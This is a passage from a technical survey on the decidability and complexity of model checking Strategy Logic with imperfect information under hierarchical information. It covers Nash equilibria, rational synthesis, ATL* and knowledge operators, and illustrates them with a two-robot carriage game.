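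A controller that loses a sensor is in the opposite situation. Let o be what controller a observes with all its sensors, and oᵢ what it observes without sensor i. The formula

⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o (a, x) A G (safe ∧ ⋀ᵢ (faultᵢ → ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^oᵢ (a, x) A G safeᵢ))

means that the controller can keep the system safe and that, whenever sensor i fails, it can switch to a strategy for the remaining sensors that maintains some possibly weaker requirement safeᵢ. The inner observation oᵢ is coarser than o, so the formula is not hierarchical.

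An algorithm can still check this particular formula in two stages. The inner part ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^oᵢ (a, x) A G safeᵢ gives the only bound player a new strategy, so its truth depends on the current state and not on the old strategy. The algorithm can therefore evaluate the inner part at every state first and replace it with a new atom. This evaluation is decidable for a single player with a partial view. After the replacement, the formula has only one strategy quantifier.

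This shortcut fails if a second component b keeps its strategy while a switches. Whether a's new strategy works then depends on what b does, so the algorithm cannot evaluate the inner part separately. The decidability theorem does not cover this case.

### Turning strategies into labels on a tree

To prove the theorem, Berthon and colleagues translate SLii into QCTL*ii, a simpler logic without players or strategies. QCTL*ii extends CTL*, a temporal logic whose operators E and A mean "on some path" and "on all paths" of a tree. Here the tree has a node for every history of the game. QCTL*ii adds a quantifier over labels, written ∃^o p. The formula ∃^o p φ means that one can choose the nodes at which p is true so that φ holds. The labels must be uniform, so p must have the same truth value at any two nodes that look the same under observation o.

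Each state is a tuple, and an observation is a set of components. In the carriage game, the tuples are as follows:

| Position | Colour component | Texture component | Exact position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 2} | {0, 1} | 0 |
| 1 | {1} | {0, 1} | 1 |
| 2 | {0, 2} | {2} | 2 |

A quantifier with observation "colour" has access to only the first component, and one with observation "full" has access to all three. The translation includes the components of all coarser observations, so that a finer observation always corresponds to a larger set of components. Including them reveals nothing new.

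A strategy x for the carriage game becomes two labels, x_push and x_wait, which are true at the nodes where x allows the respective action. The formula ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^colour φ becomes

∃^colour x_push ∃^colour x_wait (A G (x_push ∨ x_wait) ∧ φ′),

where φ′ is the translation of φ. The part with A G ensures that the strategy allows at least one action at every node. For deterministic strategies, it requires exactly one.

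The translation removes bindings and only records which agent uses which strategy. When it reaches an operator A or E, it restricts the paths to those that follow these strategies. For example, the carriage moves from 0 to 1 only if robot 1 pushes and robot 2 waits, so if robot 1 uses x and robot 2 is free, a path may take this step only where x_push is true.

The labels belong to histories because the players have perfect recall. *Quantified CTL with imperfect information* (2016) also considers a version in which the labels belong to states, which corresponds to memoryless strategies. Model checking for this version is PSPACE-complete, with no restriction on the order of the quantifiers.

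### Eliminating one quantifier

The algorithm for hierarchical formulas works from the inside out and builds a tree automaton for each part. Suppose it has an alternating automaton for φ and now has to handle ∃^o p φ. This takes three steps:

1. **Narrowing.** The algorithm builds an automaton for a smaller tree, in which all nodes that o cannot tell apart become a single node. The new automaton accepts a labelling of the smaller tree if the old one accepts the labelling that results from copying each label back to all the original nodes. This step takes linear time.
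2. **Conversion.** The algorithm turns this alternating automaton into a nondeterministic one. If the alternating automaton has n states and ℓ parity numbers, the result may have 2^O(nℓ log(nℓ)) states.
3. **Projection.** The algorithm removes p from the input and lets the automaton guess at each node whether p is true.

If the observation is "colour" and a carriage starts at 0, there are three histories after one round, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), but the narrowed tree has only two nodes, because (0, 0) and (0, 2) look the same. After n rounds, the narrowed tree has 2^n nodes instead of 3^n. The label the automaton guesses at a node applies to all the histories that the node represents, so the labelling is always uniform.

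As in the Kupferman–Vardi method for pipelines, the conversion ensures that the automaton makes only one guess at each node. Without the conversion, the copy that checks (0, 0) could guess that robot 1 pushes while the copy that checks (0, 2) guesses that robot 1 waits.

For a pipeline, the algorithm can eliminate the best-informed process first, but in an SLii formula the nesting of the quantifiers fixes the order, so the innermost quantifier must have the finest observation.

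The algorithm fails on formulas that are not hierarchical, such as ⟦x⟧^full ⟨⟨y⟩⟩^colour φ. To eliminate y, it has to narrow the tree to colours, which merges (0, 0) and (0, 2). But x may prescribe "wait" after the first history and "push" after the second, and the merged node can carry only one of these labels. The algorithm cannot return to the larger tree afterwards, because the automaton for the inner part can no longer read what x prescribes there. If the two observations were swapped, x would have the same label at both nodes, so merging them would lose nothing.

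Without the restriction, QCTL*ii is undecidable, even if every quantifier observes either everything or nothing. A label chosen by a quantifier that observes nothing has the same value at all nodes of the same depth. If a formula also requires such a label p to be true at exactly one node on every path, p marks one complete level of the tree. When the quantifier that chooses p is inside quantifiers that observe everything, the formula can use this level to state that two nodes on distant branches have the same depth. Monadic second-order logic on the binary tree is undecidable when it can compare depths in this way, and Berthon and colleagues translate it into QCTL*ii. If the quantifiers that observe nothing all come first, the formula is hierarchical and the problem is decidable.

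When a formula has several parts whose quantifiers observe different things, the algorithm must narrow the automata for these parts to the components they share before combining them. Berthon and colleagues note that they wrongly omitted this step for formulas with path operators in their 2017 conference paper, and they add it in the later version.

### Goals that players cannot observe

A common way to check a formula on a game tree is to build an automaton for the formula and run it on the tree. This does not work well after narrowing, because the node that represents both (0, 0) and (0, 2) would need one truth value for pos2, which is false after the first history and true after the second. One could avoid the problem by requiring every strategy to observe the truth value of every atom, but that would rule out many goals.

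Berthon and colleagues instead store the position of the game in the automaton's state, and the input tree carries only the labels that the quantifiers introduce. At the node for (0, 0) and (0, 2), one copy of the automaton is in position 0 and another is in position 2. Both read the same action for robot 1, but each evaluates pos2 at its own position. Once the algorithm has eliminated all quantifiers, no labels remain, so it only has to test whether the automaton accepts a blank tree, which amounts to solving a parity game with perfect information.

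SLii can therefore express goals that the players cannot observe. For instance, robot 1 might have to bring the carriage to position 2 even though it cannot tell position 2 from position 0. Such goals are common in program design, where a component must behave correctly but need not be able to verify that the system has reached the desired state.

### Simulation depth

The simulation depth of a formula is the largest number of conversions from alternating to nondeterministic automata that the algorithm has to perform one inside another. One can calculate it from the formula and the observations by working from the inside out, while keeping track of whether the current automaton is nondeterministic or alternating:

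- An atom has depth 0 and a nondeterministic automaton.
- Negation leaves the depth unchanged and makes the automaton alternating.
- A disjunction has the larger of its two parts' depths, and its automaton is nondeterministic only if both parts have nondeterministic automata.
- E ψ has depth 0 and a nondeterministic automaton if ψ contains only atoms, Boolean and temporal operators. Otherwise its automaton is alternating, and its depth is the largest depth of the state formulas inside ψ.
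- A strategy quantifier adds 1 and makes the automaton nondeterministic. It adds nothing if the automaton is already nondeterministic and no narrowing is necessary.

Narrowing is unnecessary if the quantifier observes exactly what all the quantifiers in its scope observe in common. If its scope contains no quantifiers, it must observe everything.

Consider the synthesis problem for two processes with different observations, where o₂ is finer than o₁:

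⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩^o₁ ⟨⟨x₂⟩⟩^o₂ (a₁, x₁)(a₂, x₂) A ψ.

Since A ψ abbreviates ¬E ¬ψ, the calculation starts with E ¬ψ:

| Part of the formula | Depth | Automaton | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| E ¬ψ | 0 | nondeterministic | it guesses a play on which ψ is false |
| A ψ | 0 | alternating | negation |
| ⟨⟨x₂⟩⟩^o₂ … | 1 | nondeterministic | the automaton for A ψ is alternating |
| ⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩^o₁ … | 2 | nondeterministic | narrowing from o₂ to o₁ makes the automaton alternating again |

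The formula has depth 2. If both processes had the same observation, the last step would need no narrowing and the depth would be 1. Depth therefore differs from the usual alternation depth, which counts only switches between existential and universal quantifiers. This formula has two existential quantifiers in a row, and the second conversion is needed only because their observations differ.

In the 2020 preprint, the definition of depth for SLii compares a quantifier with the finest observation in its scope, whereas the definition for QCTL*ii uses what all the inner quantifiers have in common. The resulting depths can differ. For example, if three processes have only two different views and the two processes with the coarser view come first, the depth is 2 under the QCTL*ii definition and 3 under the SLii definition. The algorithm needs only two conversions in this case, which matches the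 QCTL*ii definition. The paper's calculation for games with k different observations also requires that definition, which is the one used above.

### What each level of depth costs

For every k ≥ 1, model checking is (k + 1)-EXPTIME-complete for hierarchical instances with simulation depth at most k. Each of the k conversions adds one exponential, and translating the temporal goals into word automata adds another. For formulas of QCTL*ii, the running time is a tower of k + 1 exponentials in the length of the formula but only k in the size of the structure.

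This explains why the complexity of deciding whether a ranked team with k different views can reach a target is one exponential lower. The goal is the same short formula in every case, so translating it does not add an exponential.

Berthon and colleagues give k-EXPTIME as the complexity of distributed synthesis for temporal specifications in general. They attribute the difference between this and the complexity of checking formulas of depth k to alternation, which lets such formulas express harder problems than synthesis, such as the existence of Nash equilibria. But this difference disappears for a single process if the length of the specification is counted as part of the input. The formula ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o (a, x) A ψ has depth 1, and checking it is 2EXPTIME-hard even when the process observes everything.

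The lower bound for depth k does not depend on hidden information either, because it comes from a result of Laroussinie and Markey on formulas with perfect information and up to k blocks of alternating quantifiers. Every SLii formula is hierarchical if all observations are "full", so the theorem also gives precise bounds for Strategy Logic with perfect information and the outcome quantifier. Berthon and colleagues note that the exact complexity of the usual version without this quantifier was still unknown. That version needs extra strategy quantifiers to express "on some path", which increases the depth.

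Evaluating parts of the formula separately, as with the lost sensor, can often reduce the computation needed. This works for any part that contains no strategy variables from outside and that rebinds or releases every bound player before its first outcome quantifier. The algorithm evaluates such a part at every state and replaces it with an atom. The height of the tower then depends on the deepest single part, not on the depth of the whole formula. For example, nesting ATL* operators does not increase the height, because each operator discards all earlier strategies.

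### Coordination Logic

Finkbeiner and Schewe had already built hierarchical information into a logic in 2010. In their Coordination Logic, a quantifier ∃C ∃s introduces a set C of inputs, called coordination variables, together with a strategy s. The strategy may depend on the inputs in C and on all inputs introduced further out. For instance, in

∃{c₁} ∃s₁ ∃{c₂} ∃s₂ φ,

s₁ depends on c₁, and s₂ depends on c₁ and c₂. Inner strategies thus always observe at least as much as outer ones, so every formula is hierarchical and model checking is always decidable.

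Berthon and colleagues translate every Coordination Logic instance into a hierarchical instance of SLii. The translation goes through QCTL*ii, where each strategy variable becomes a label whose quantifier observes the inputs available to that strategy. In the resulting SLii instances, every strategy observes the truth values of all the atoms in the original model. Hierarchical instances in general do not require this, so they cover more problems.

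Coordination Logic therefore cannot directly express goals that depend on facts hidden from some of the strategies. This limits its use in distributed synthesis, where a specification may mention variables that some processes cannot observe. It matters less for players who choose their own goals, since they can usually observe whether they have reached those goals.

### Hidden information as a comparison between plays

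Uniformity is a hyperproperty, a condition that relates several plays to one another, so a formula can also express it by comparing plays, without using observations. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) uses this idea to connect SLii with HyperSL, a version of Strategy Logic in which all strategies have full information but a temporal formula can refer to several plays at once. For example, a HyperSL formula can require that one combination of strategies reach a goal at least as fast as another.

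The translation from SLii into HyperSL removes the observation from each quantifier and adds a formula that compares all pairs of plays in which some player uses the strategy. The game has to record the last actions so that the formula can refer to them. The reverse translation builds a game that runs several copies of the original in parallel, one for each play that the HyperSL formula mentions. Each copy has its own players, whose strategies depend only on that copy's state. Both translations apply only to formulas without strategy quantifiers inside temporal operators, so they cover neither the clearance formula nor the sensor formula.

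Beutner and Finkbeiner suggest that the connection could help transfer decidability results between the two logics. This is not straightforward for hierarchical instances, because strategies for different copies of a game have incomparable observations. A translated formula is therefore not hierarchical if it nests a quantifier for one copy inside a quantifier for another.

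## Nash equilibria, coalitions and knowledge under hierarchical information

An algorithm can decide a formula of Strategy Logic with imperfect information (SLii) if the strategies quantified further inside the formula can use at least as much information as those quantified further out. The natural formula for a Nash equilibrium doesn't meet this condition, even when the players are ranked by how much they observe. Berthon and colleagues found an equivalent formula that does.

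### Deviating players may as well see everything

Number the players so that player 1 observes least and player n observes most, and let ψᵢ be the goal of player i. The natural formula is

⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩^o₁ … ⟨⟨xₙ⟩⟩^oₙ (1, x₁) … (n, xₙ) ⋀ᵢ [(⟨⟨yᵢ⟩⟩^oᵢ (i, yᵢ) A ψᵢ) → A ψᵢ].

The quantifiers for the planned strategies x₁ to xₙ are in the order a hierarchical formula requires. But the quantifier for y₁, the strategy to which player 1 might switch, lies inside the quantifier for xₙ, although player 1 observes less than player n. The formula is therefore not hierarchical unless all players have the same observation. Moving the quantifier for y₁ outwards would change the formula's meaning, because whether player 1 benefits from switching depends on the other players' planned strategies.

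The repair gives every deviating player perfect information and replaces A, "on all plays", with E, "on some play". The part in square brackets becomes

(⟨⟨yᵢ⟩⟩^full (i, yᵢ) E ψᵢ) → E ψᵢ.

The formula is now hierarchical in every game with ranked players. If all strategies are deterministic, it also means the same as before:

1. Once every player has a deterministic strategy, only one play is possible, so A ψᵢ and E ψᵢ are equivalent.
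2. If player i can reach its goal by switching to a uniform strategy, it can do so with perfect information, because a fully informed player can follow any uniform strategy.
3. Conversely, suppose a fully informed strategy σ reaches the goal, and let π be the resulting play. Define a new strategy σ′ as follows. After a history that looks to player i like the beginning of π of the same length, σ′ takes the action that σ takes at that point of π. After any other history, it takes some fixed action. This strategy is uniform, and since the other players' strategies have not changed, it produces the same play π.

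For example, suppose the carriage starts at 0, robot 1 sees the colour of the floor and robot 2 sees nothing. Robot 1 wants the carriage to be at position 1 after exactly one of the first two rounds, and robot 2 wants to prevent this. A strategy for robot 2 is then just a list of actions, and robot 1 has a winning reply to each list:

| Robot 2's actions | Robot 1's reply | Positions of the carriage |
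|---|---|---|
| wait, wait | wait, push | 0, 0, 1 |
| wait, push | push, wait | 0, 1, 0 |
| push, wait | push, push | 0, 0, 1 |
| push, push | wait, wait | 0, 2, 1 |

The replies are also lists of actions, so robot 1 could follow them without observing anything. Robot 2 can likewise defeat any fixed strategy of robot 1 with a list that copies robot 1's moves and keeps the carriage at 0. One robot can therefore always gain by switching strategies, so there is no equilibrium.

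Hidden information still matters for the planned strategies, which have to work even when other players deviate. If robot 2 saw everything, it could push in the first round, then push again if the carriage is at 0 and wait if it is at 2. The carriage would never be at position 1 in these two rounds, so this strategy would form an equilibrium with any strategy of robot 1. Robot 2 cannot follow this strategy if it sees nothing, because its second action depends on the carriage's position.

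The equivalence fails for strategies that allow several actions. Suppose robot 2's strategy always allows both actions, and robot 1's goal is to keep the carriage away from position 1 forever. Robot 1 then has to succeed on many plays at once, which it can do with perfect information but not when it sees only colours.

### How much the equilibrium formula costs

The simulation depth of a formula counts the nested automaton conversions needed to check it. For n players with n different observations, it works out as follows:

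| Part of the repaired formula | Depth | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| E ψᵢ | 0 | nondeterministic |
| ⟨⟨yᵢ⟩⟩^full (i, yᵢ) E ψᵢ | 0 | nondeterministic |
| the conjunction of all implications | 0 | alternating |
| the same with ⟨⟨xₙ⟩⟩^oₙ in front | 1 | nondeterministic |
| the same with ⟨⟨xₙ₋₁⟩⟩^oₙ₋₁ in front | 2 | nondeterministic |
| the whole formula | n | nondeterministic |

Players who share an observation together need only one conversion, so with k different observations the depth is k. Deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is therefore in (k + 1)-EXPTIME, or 3-EXPTIME for the two robots above. Using E instead of A avoids one exponential, because the automaton for A ψᵢ is alternating and the quantifier for yᵢ would require its own conversion.

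Berthon and colleagues report that, without a ranking, the problem is decidable for two players but undecidable for more. The decidable cases already known for more than two players rely on public signals or public actions. They also allow some information that is not hierarchical, such as private actions or incomparable knowledge of the initial state, so neither this approach nor the hierarchical one replaces the other.

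### Environments with goals of their own

Ordinary synthesis looks for programs that work however the environment behaves. Rational synthesis instead assumes that the environment consists of components with known goals, whose strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Berthon and colleagues extend rational synthesis to systems with several components that have different views.

Let x₁ to xₙ be the strategies of the system's components, y₁ to yₘ those of the environment's components, and φ the temporal specification. Let eq mean that no component of the environment can gain by switching. Leaving out the observations and bindings, the two versions of the problem are:

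| Version | Formula | Condition for decidability |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative: the designer may propose an equilibrium to the environment | ⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩…⟨⟨xₙ⟩⟩⟨⟨y₁⟩⟩…⟨⟨yₘ⟩⟩(eq ∧ A φ) | all components are ranked |
| Non-cooperative: the environment may settle on any equilibrium | ⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩…⟨⟨xₙ⟩⟩⟦y₁⟧…⟦yₘ⟧(eq → A φ) | all components are ranked, and every component of the environment observes at least as much as every component of the system |

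Both results are for deterministic strategies and use the same repair for the switches inside eq. In the cooperative version, all the outer quantifiers are existential, so one can sort them from the worst-informed component to the best-informed. In the non-cooperative version, the environment's strategies may depend on the system's, so the system's quantifiers must stay outside the environment's. This is why the environment must be at least as well informed as the system.

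A designer can meet this condition by assuming that the environment sees everything. A system that copes with all equilibria of a fully informed environment also copes with those of the real one. This follows from the argument above, since an equilibrium among less informed components remains an equilibrium when components that switch strategies may use perfect information. If no such system exists, the reason may be an equilibrium that the real environment lacks the information to play.

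The non-cooperative formula is also true if the system can choose strategies for which the environment has no equilibrium, since eq is then always false. If the two robots form the environment and have the goals from the example without an equilibrium, the formula holds even for a specification that no system could meet. Adding ⟨⟨y₁⟩⟩…⟨⟨yₘ⟩⟩eq as a conjunct to the universal part excludes such cases and keeps the formula hierarchical under the same condition.

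If the environment is fully informed, the original formulas are already hierarchical once the system's components are ranked. Decidability then extends to strategies that allow a choice among several actions. The method does not cover subgame-perfect equilibria, whose strategies must form an equilibrium in every subgame. With hidden information, a subgame must start in a situation that all players know, and Berthon and colleagues do not know how to express this in SLii.

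### Why ATL* coalitions may come in any order

Suppose robot 1 observes more than robot 2. In the ATL* formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F ⟨⟨2⟩⟩G p, the outer strategic operator belongs to the better-informed robot, so the formula's translation into SLii is not hierarchical. An algorithm can still decide the formula, because each strategic operator in ATL* discards earlier strategies.

In *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall*, Berthon and colleagues turn this observation into a transfer theorem. ATL* model checking is decidable on a class of games if the class meets two conditions:

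- For every game in the class, every coalition A and every goal that an automaton on infinite words can describe, an algorithm can decide whether A can guarantee the goal.
- If the class contains a game, it also contains the same game started from any position that a play can reach.

The algorithm begins with an innermost formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, in which ψ has only temporal and Boolean operators. It treats the players outside A as part of nature and solves the resulting game from every reachable position. It then replaces ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ with a new atom that is true at the positions where A can win, and repeats this for the next operator. In the example, it marks the positions from which robot 2 can keep p true, then checks whether robot 1 can reach a marked position.

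One truth value per position is enough because the semantics is objective, meaning that a strategy has to succeed only from the actual history. All continuations of that history share the same past, so earlier observations cannot help a player tell them apart.

The theorem applies to games whose ranking is fixed or changes during play. It does not apply to games in which a ranking only recurs, because Berwanger and colleagues proved those decidable only for goals that all players can observe. Even if everyone can observe the original atoms, a new atom may depend on a hidden part of the position, so the method works for these games only when the formula has no nested coalitions, apart from coalitions of nobody or of all players.

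The proof solves a separate game for each coalition, so it needs a ranking only within each coalition. In the original carriage game, where one robot sees colours and the other textures, an algorithm can therefore decide every ATL* formula whose coalitions each contain a single robot. For larger coalitions, the complexity is non-elementary if the number of different views is not fixed.

Any new class of decidable games that meets both conditions will yield a new result for ATL*. In synchronous systems, such classes still tend to involve a ranking. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026), for example, describes hierarchical information as a recurring condition in decidability results.

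### When earlier strategies stay in force

In ATL* with strategy context, players keep their strategies until the formula replaces them or releases the players. To distinguish its operator from the ordinary one, write it as ⟨·A·⟩. Suppose again that the carriage starts at 0, robot 1 sees colours and robot 2 sees nothing, and compare

⟨⟨2⟩⟩X ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1 and ⟨·2·⟩X ⟨·1·⟩G ¬pos1.

The ATL* formula is false because robot 2 is free again when the inner operator takes effect, and robot 1 cannot keep the carriage away from position 1 against every behaviour of robot 2. The formula with strategy context is true because robot 2 can commit to always pushing, which takes the carriage to 0 or 2 in the first round. Robot 2 must then keep pushing, so robot 1 can hold the carriage in place by pushing too.

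Replacing inner formulas with atoms no longer works, because the truth of an inner formula depends on the strategies the agents are following, and there are infinitely many possible strategies. The order in which coalitions are nested therefore matters. Berthon and colleagues prove decidability if each coalition in the formula is ranked and every member of an inner coalition observes at least as much as every member of the coalitions around it. The example meets this condition, but it would not if the robots swapped places.

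The proof adapts an earlier translation for perfect information, which represents strategies as labels on a tree and uses an extra label to mark the plays that follow them. Choosing the extra label requires perfect information, so in a nested formula its quantifier would enclose quantifiers over strategies with less information. Berthon and colleagues avoid this by describing the plays with a temporal formula instead. Model checking is non-elementary, as it is with perfect information.

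### Agreeing on a code

Goals can also concern what players know. For ranked players, the decidability of synthesis with such goals depends on whether the players know one another's strategies (the informed reading of the knowledge operator) or not (the uninformed reading).

Van der Meyden and Wilke give an example from computer security. A user called High has access to secret data, a user called Low does not, and High can see everything Low sees. An analyst wants to know whether the two can collude to pass a secret bit p to Low. The specification is

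F (K_Low p ∨ K_Low ¬p).

Suppose High can switch a lamp that Low can see. On the informed reading, they succeed by agreeing that High turns the lamp on if and only if p is true. They fail on the uninformed reading because Low also considers histories in which High breaks the agreement. An analyst looking for leaks would want the informed reading, since colluding users can agree on a code in advance.

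Van der Meyden and Vardi show in *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) that synthesis for a single player is decidable on the informed reading. In an earlier version, they conjectured that it might also be decidable for several ranked players. Van der Meyden and Wilke refuted this by showing that the problem is undecidable even for two players, one of whom sees the whole state while the other sees nothing.

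The difficulty is that what the players know depends on the strategies being sought. For a player who sees nothing, ¬K¬φ means that φ is true after some history of the same length that follows the chosen strategies. A specification can therefore require that whenever one event occurs on some branch of the strategy tree, another occurs at the same depth on a distant branch. Tree automata cannot check such requirements, and ranking the players does not rule them out. Van der Meyden and Wilke prove undecidability using lossy counter machines, simple programs whose counters may lose part of their value at any time.

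Synthesis becomes decidable again if knowledge operators occur only positively, meaning under an even number of negations. Such a specification can require that players learn something, but it cannot require that they remain ignorant. Van der Meyden and Wilke reduce this case to synthesis without knowledge operators, which is decidable for ranked players. The formula for High and Low meets the condition, but a specification for anonymous messaging does not, because it must require that recipients never learn who the sender is.

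### Knowledge that does not depend on the chosen strategies

On the uninformed reading, whether a player knows a fact about the current state depends only on the game and the history. An algorithm can therefore evaluate such knowledge without knowing which strategies the players will use. Maubert and Murano build on this in a logic that adds knowledge operators to SLii. They prove that model checking is decidable if the formula meets two conditions:

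- Inner strategy quantifiers observe at least as much as outer ones, as in SLii.
- Every knowledge formula K_a φ is free, which means that φ makes no statement about the outcomes of strategies chosen outside it.

For example, ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o (a, x) K_a A X p is not allowed, because A ranges over the plays that follow x. If, after K_a, the formula releases player a from x or gives it a new strategy, the knowledge formula is free. The order of observations applies only to strategy quantifiers, so a formula may mention the knowledge of players whose observations do not fit that order.

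The proof uses k-trees, which are finite summaries of what players know. In the carriage game, a 0-tree is a position. A 1-tree consists of the actual position and, for each robot, the set of positions it considers possible. A 2-tree contains sets of 1-trees, and so on. There are finitely many k-trees, and they are enough to evaluate formulas that nest knowledge operators at most k deep. The complexity is non-elementary.

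As in SLii, a new strategy can bring a new observation, but players still remember what they saw before. If the carriage is at 0 and robot 1 switches from a colour-based strategy to a texture-based one, it observes the same position by both colour and texture. The colour rules out position 1 and the texture rules out position 2, so robot 1 knows the carriage is at 0.

The theorem covers distributed synthesis for players ranked by information, with specifications about time and knowledge. Puchala sketched a weaker result for this problem in 2010. Specifications can also involve what players know about strategic ability, for instance by requiring that the best-informed player eventually knows that it has a strategy for always knowing p from then on.

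Maubert and Murano also apply their theorem to rational synthesis by letting deviating players use perfect information. This approach needs an extra step if a player's goal concerns its own knowledge, because in this logic a player who adopts a fully informed strategy also starts to see everything. A robot that wants to know where the carriage is could then appear to gain by switching to such a strategy, although it could not locate the carriage with its real sensors. One can fix this by adding a passive observer with the robot's original view and writing the goal in terms of what the observer knows.

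Under the uninformed reading, players do not know even their own strategies. Maubert and Murano show that letting players remember their own actions has the same effect as letting them know their own strategies, as long as they do not change strategy or observation. Two histories that look the same to a player then contain the same actions by that player, so either both follow the player's strategy or neither does.

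### Predicting moves without knowing strategies

Knowledge formulas that are not free can give odd results. *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies* illustrates this with a game of matching pennies. Player 1 places a coin heads or tails up, then player 2 does the same, and neither sees the other's coin.

In earlier versions of Strategy Logic with knowledge, player 1 knows before the first move whether the coins will match, because only one history is possible at that point and the knowledge operator keeps everyone's strategies fixed when it looks ahead. After both moves, on the uninformed reading, player 1 no longer knows whether they match. In the terms of *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies*, this semantics fits neither players who know each other's strategies nor players who do not. Free knowledge formulas avoid the problem because they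 do not refer to the strategies that the operator keeps fixed.

The paper's own semantics specifies whose strategies each player knows, and K ranges over all strategies of the remaining players as well as over histories. Player 1 then knows the result in advance only if it knows both strategies. If it knows only player 2's, it learns the result when it places its own coin. Model checking with this semantics is undecidable for ranked players, even for formulas that fix all strategies at the start of play, but it is decidable when all actions are public.

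## What each restriction excludes and what can be done with excluded games

Public actions and hierarchical information cover different games. Berthon and colleagues call the two assumptions orthogonal, and five typical systems illustrate the difference.

| System | Public actions | Hierarchical information | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card play from a deck dealt in advance | yes | no | Everyone sees each card as it is played, but each player holds cards that the others cannot see. |
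| Users ranked by security clearance who cannot see all actions | no | yes | Level 2 sees everything that level 1 sees, but level 1 does not see what level 2 does. |
| Two components, each with its own sensor | no | no | Each component receives an endless stream of readings that the other cannot see. |
| Three peers who send each other private messages | no | no | Each peer misses the messages between the other two, so no peer sees everything another sees. |
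| A controller that loses a sensor | no | no, in the formula with a change of strategy | The controller notices disturbances only through its sensors, and its new strategy observes less than the old one. |

A system can also meet both conditions. In the muddy children game, everyone hears every statement, so the actions are public. The father sees everything a child sees, so he and any one child form a ranked coalition.

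Some questions remain decidable even when a game fails both conditions. Each of the two components with sensors can be analysed alone, as a single player with a partial view. Synthesis for the three peers is decidable as long as they all see the same outside events, because each can then work out the others' messages from the agreed strategies. But if one peer receives private information in every round, it can forward different parts to the other two. Those two then form an information fork, which makes synthesis undecidable.

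The controller can avoid the problem if the modeller puts the loss of the sensor into the game instead of the formula. Let o′ be an observation that shows each sensor's reading until the sensor fails and a blank from then on. The formula

⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o′ (a, x) A G [(¬failed → safe) ∧ ⋀ᵢ (failedᵢ → safeᵢ)]

has only one strategy quantifier, so it is hierarchical. It differs slightly from the original. The controller must now choose its emergency plan from what it has observed, whereas the original requires only that a suitable plan exists after the actual history. This version also allows a second component that keeps its strategy throughout, provided that one of the two always sees at least as much as the other, even after a failure.

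### When ranked players remember their own actions

If users remember their own actions, a hierarchy of security clearances also requires higher-ranked users to see what lower-ranked users did. Suppose robot 1 ranks above robot 2 in the carriage game, and each state records the last joint action. If robot 2 remembers its own action, it can distinguish states where it just pushed from states where it just waited. In a hierarchy, robot 1 must distinguish every pair of states that robot 2 distinguishes, so robot 1 must also see whether robot 2 pushed. Berthon and colleagues note that this holds for any two ranked agents.

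The best-informed member of a team must therefore see the actions of all its teammates, while the worst-informed member needs to see only its own. The opponents' actions may stay hidden from everyone. This requirement is still much weaker than requiring public actions, since a supervisor, for example, must see what a clerk does but can act without the clerk seeing.

The extra condition makes no difference to a team that agrees on deterministic strategies, because robot 1 could work out robot 2's actions anyway. It matters when robot 2's strategy allows several actions, or when a formula releases robot 2 from its strategy during play.

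### Lost games, lost formulas and shared assumptions

The public-actions restriction limits which systems a modeller can describe, but not which formulas they can check. Belardinelli and colleagues list cake-cutting protocols, auctions and blackboard systems (where programs read and write a shared public database) among the systems that fit the restriction.

Small details can decide whether a system meets a restriction. In a sealed-bid auction, all bidders choose at the same time. Their actions are public if the auctioneer then reads out every bid, but not if the auctioneer announces only the winner and the price, because the other bidders cannot tell some losing bids apart.

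Whether an instance is hierarchical depends on both the game and the formula, so the game alone does not determine whether an algorithm applies. In the carriage game, ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^colour ⟨⟨y⟩⟩^full φ is hierarchical, but ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^colour ⟨⟨y⟩⟩^texture φ is not.

Some formulas are excluded even when the players are ranked by how much they can observe. Suppose an attacker sees the whole state of a network and a defender sees only alarms. An algorithm can check whether the attacker has a reply to every defence, because the inner strategy then has more information. It does not cover whether the defender has a reply to every attack, because the inner strategy then has less. The fix used for Nash equilibria, which gives the inner strategy full information, works here if the attacker and defender are the only players and use deterministic strategies. It fails if ordinary users also act freely on the network,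 since the defender's reply must then work on many different plays.

Both restrictions also share several assumptions about the players and the game:

- **Synchrony.** Players count rounds. Without a clock, a robot that notices only changes could not tell whether both robots had waited once or a hundred times, even if all actions were public. The number of histories it considers possible would no longer be limited by the number of initial states. For hierarchical formulas, the algorithm merges histories of equal length that look the same, and Berthon and colleagues write that this step does not seem easy to adapt to players without a clock.
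- **Perfect recall.** With memoryless strategies, neither restriction is necessary. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard algorithm for this case, which guesses a uniform strategy, deletes the transitions that the strategy never uses and checks the remaining game with an ordinary temporal logic.
- **Finitely many states.** Unbounded message queues or counters do not fit unless the modeller sets a limit on them.
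- **No probabilities.** Transitions and strategies are deterministic in most of the results, although some hierarchical ones let a strategy leave several actions open.

Adding probabilities can make a problem undecidable even for one player. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (2025) proves that model checking its logic is undecidable for randomised strategies with memory, using single-player games with goals that include conditions on probabilities. Ranking players by what they know or making their actions public cannot help in these games, because there are no other players. Model checking becomes decidable if strategies have a fixed amount of memory.

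### Is a decidable problem also tractable?

An algorithm that takes double-exponential time may be of little practical use. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) names high complexity as an obstacle to practical tools for Strategy Logic. The usual reply is that ATL* model checking has the same worst case even with perfect information, and that the time is double-exponential only in the length of the formula, which tends to be short.

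A recent tool supports this reply. *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the first dedicated model checker for full ATL* with perfect information. For infinite plays, the tool converts the temporal goal into a parity automaton, combines this automaton with the game and solves the resulting parity game. It represents sets of states by binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs for Boolean functions. In the paper's experiments, this was much faster than listing states one by one, and the parity-game method also outperformed earlier tools.

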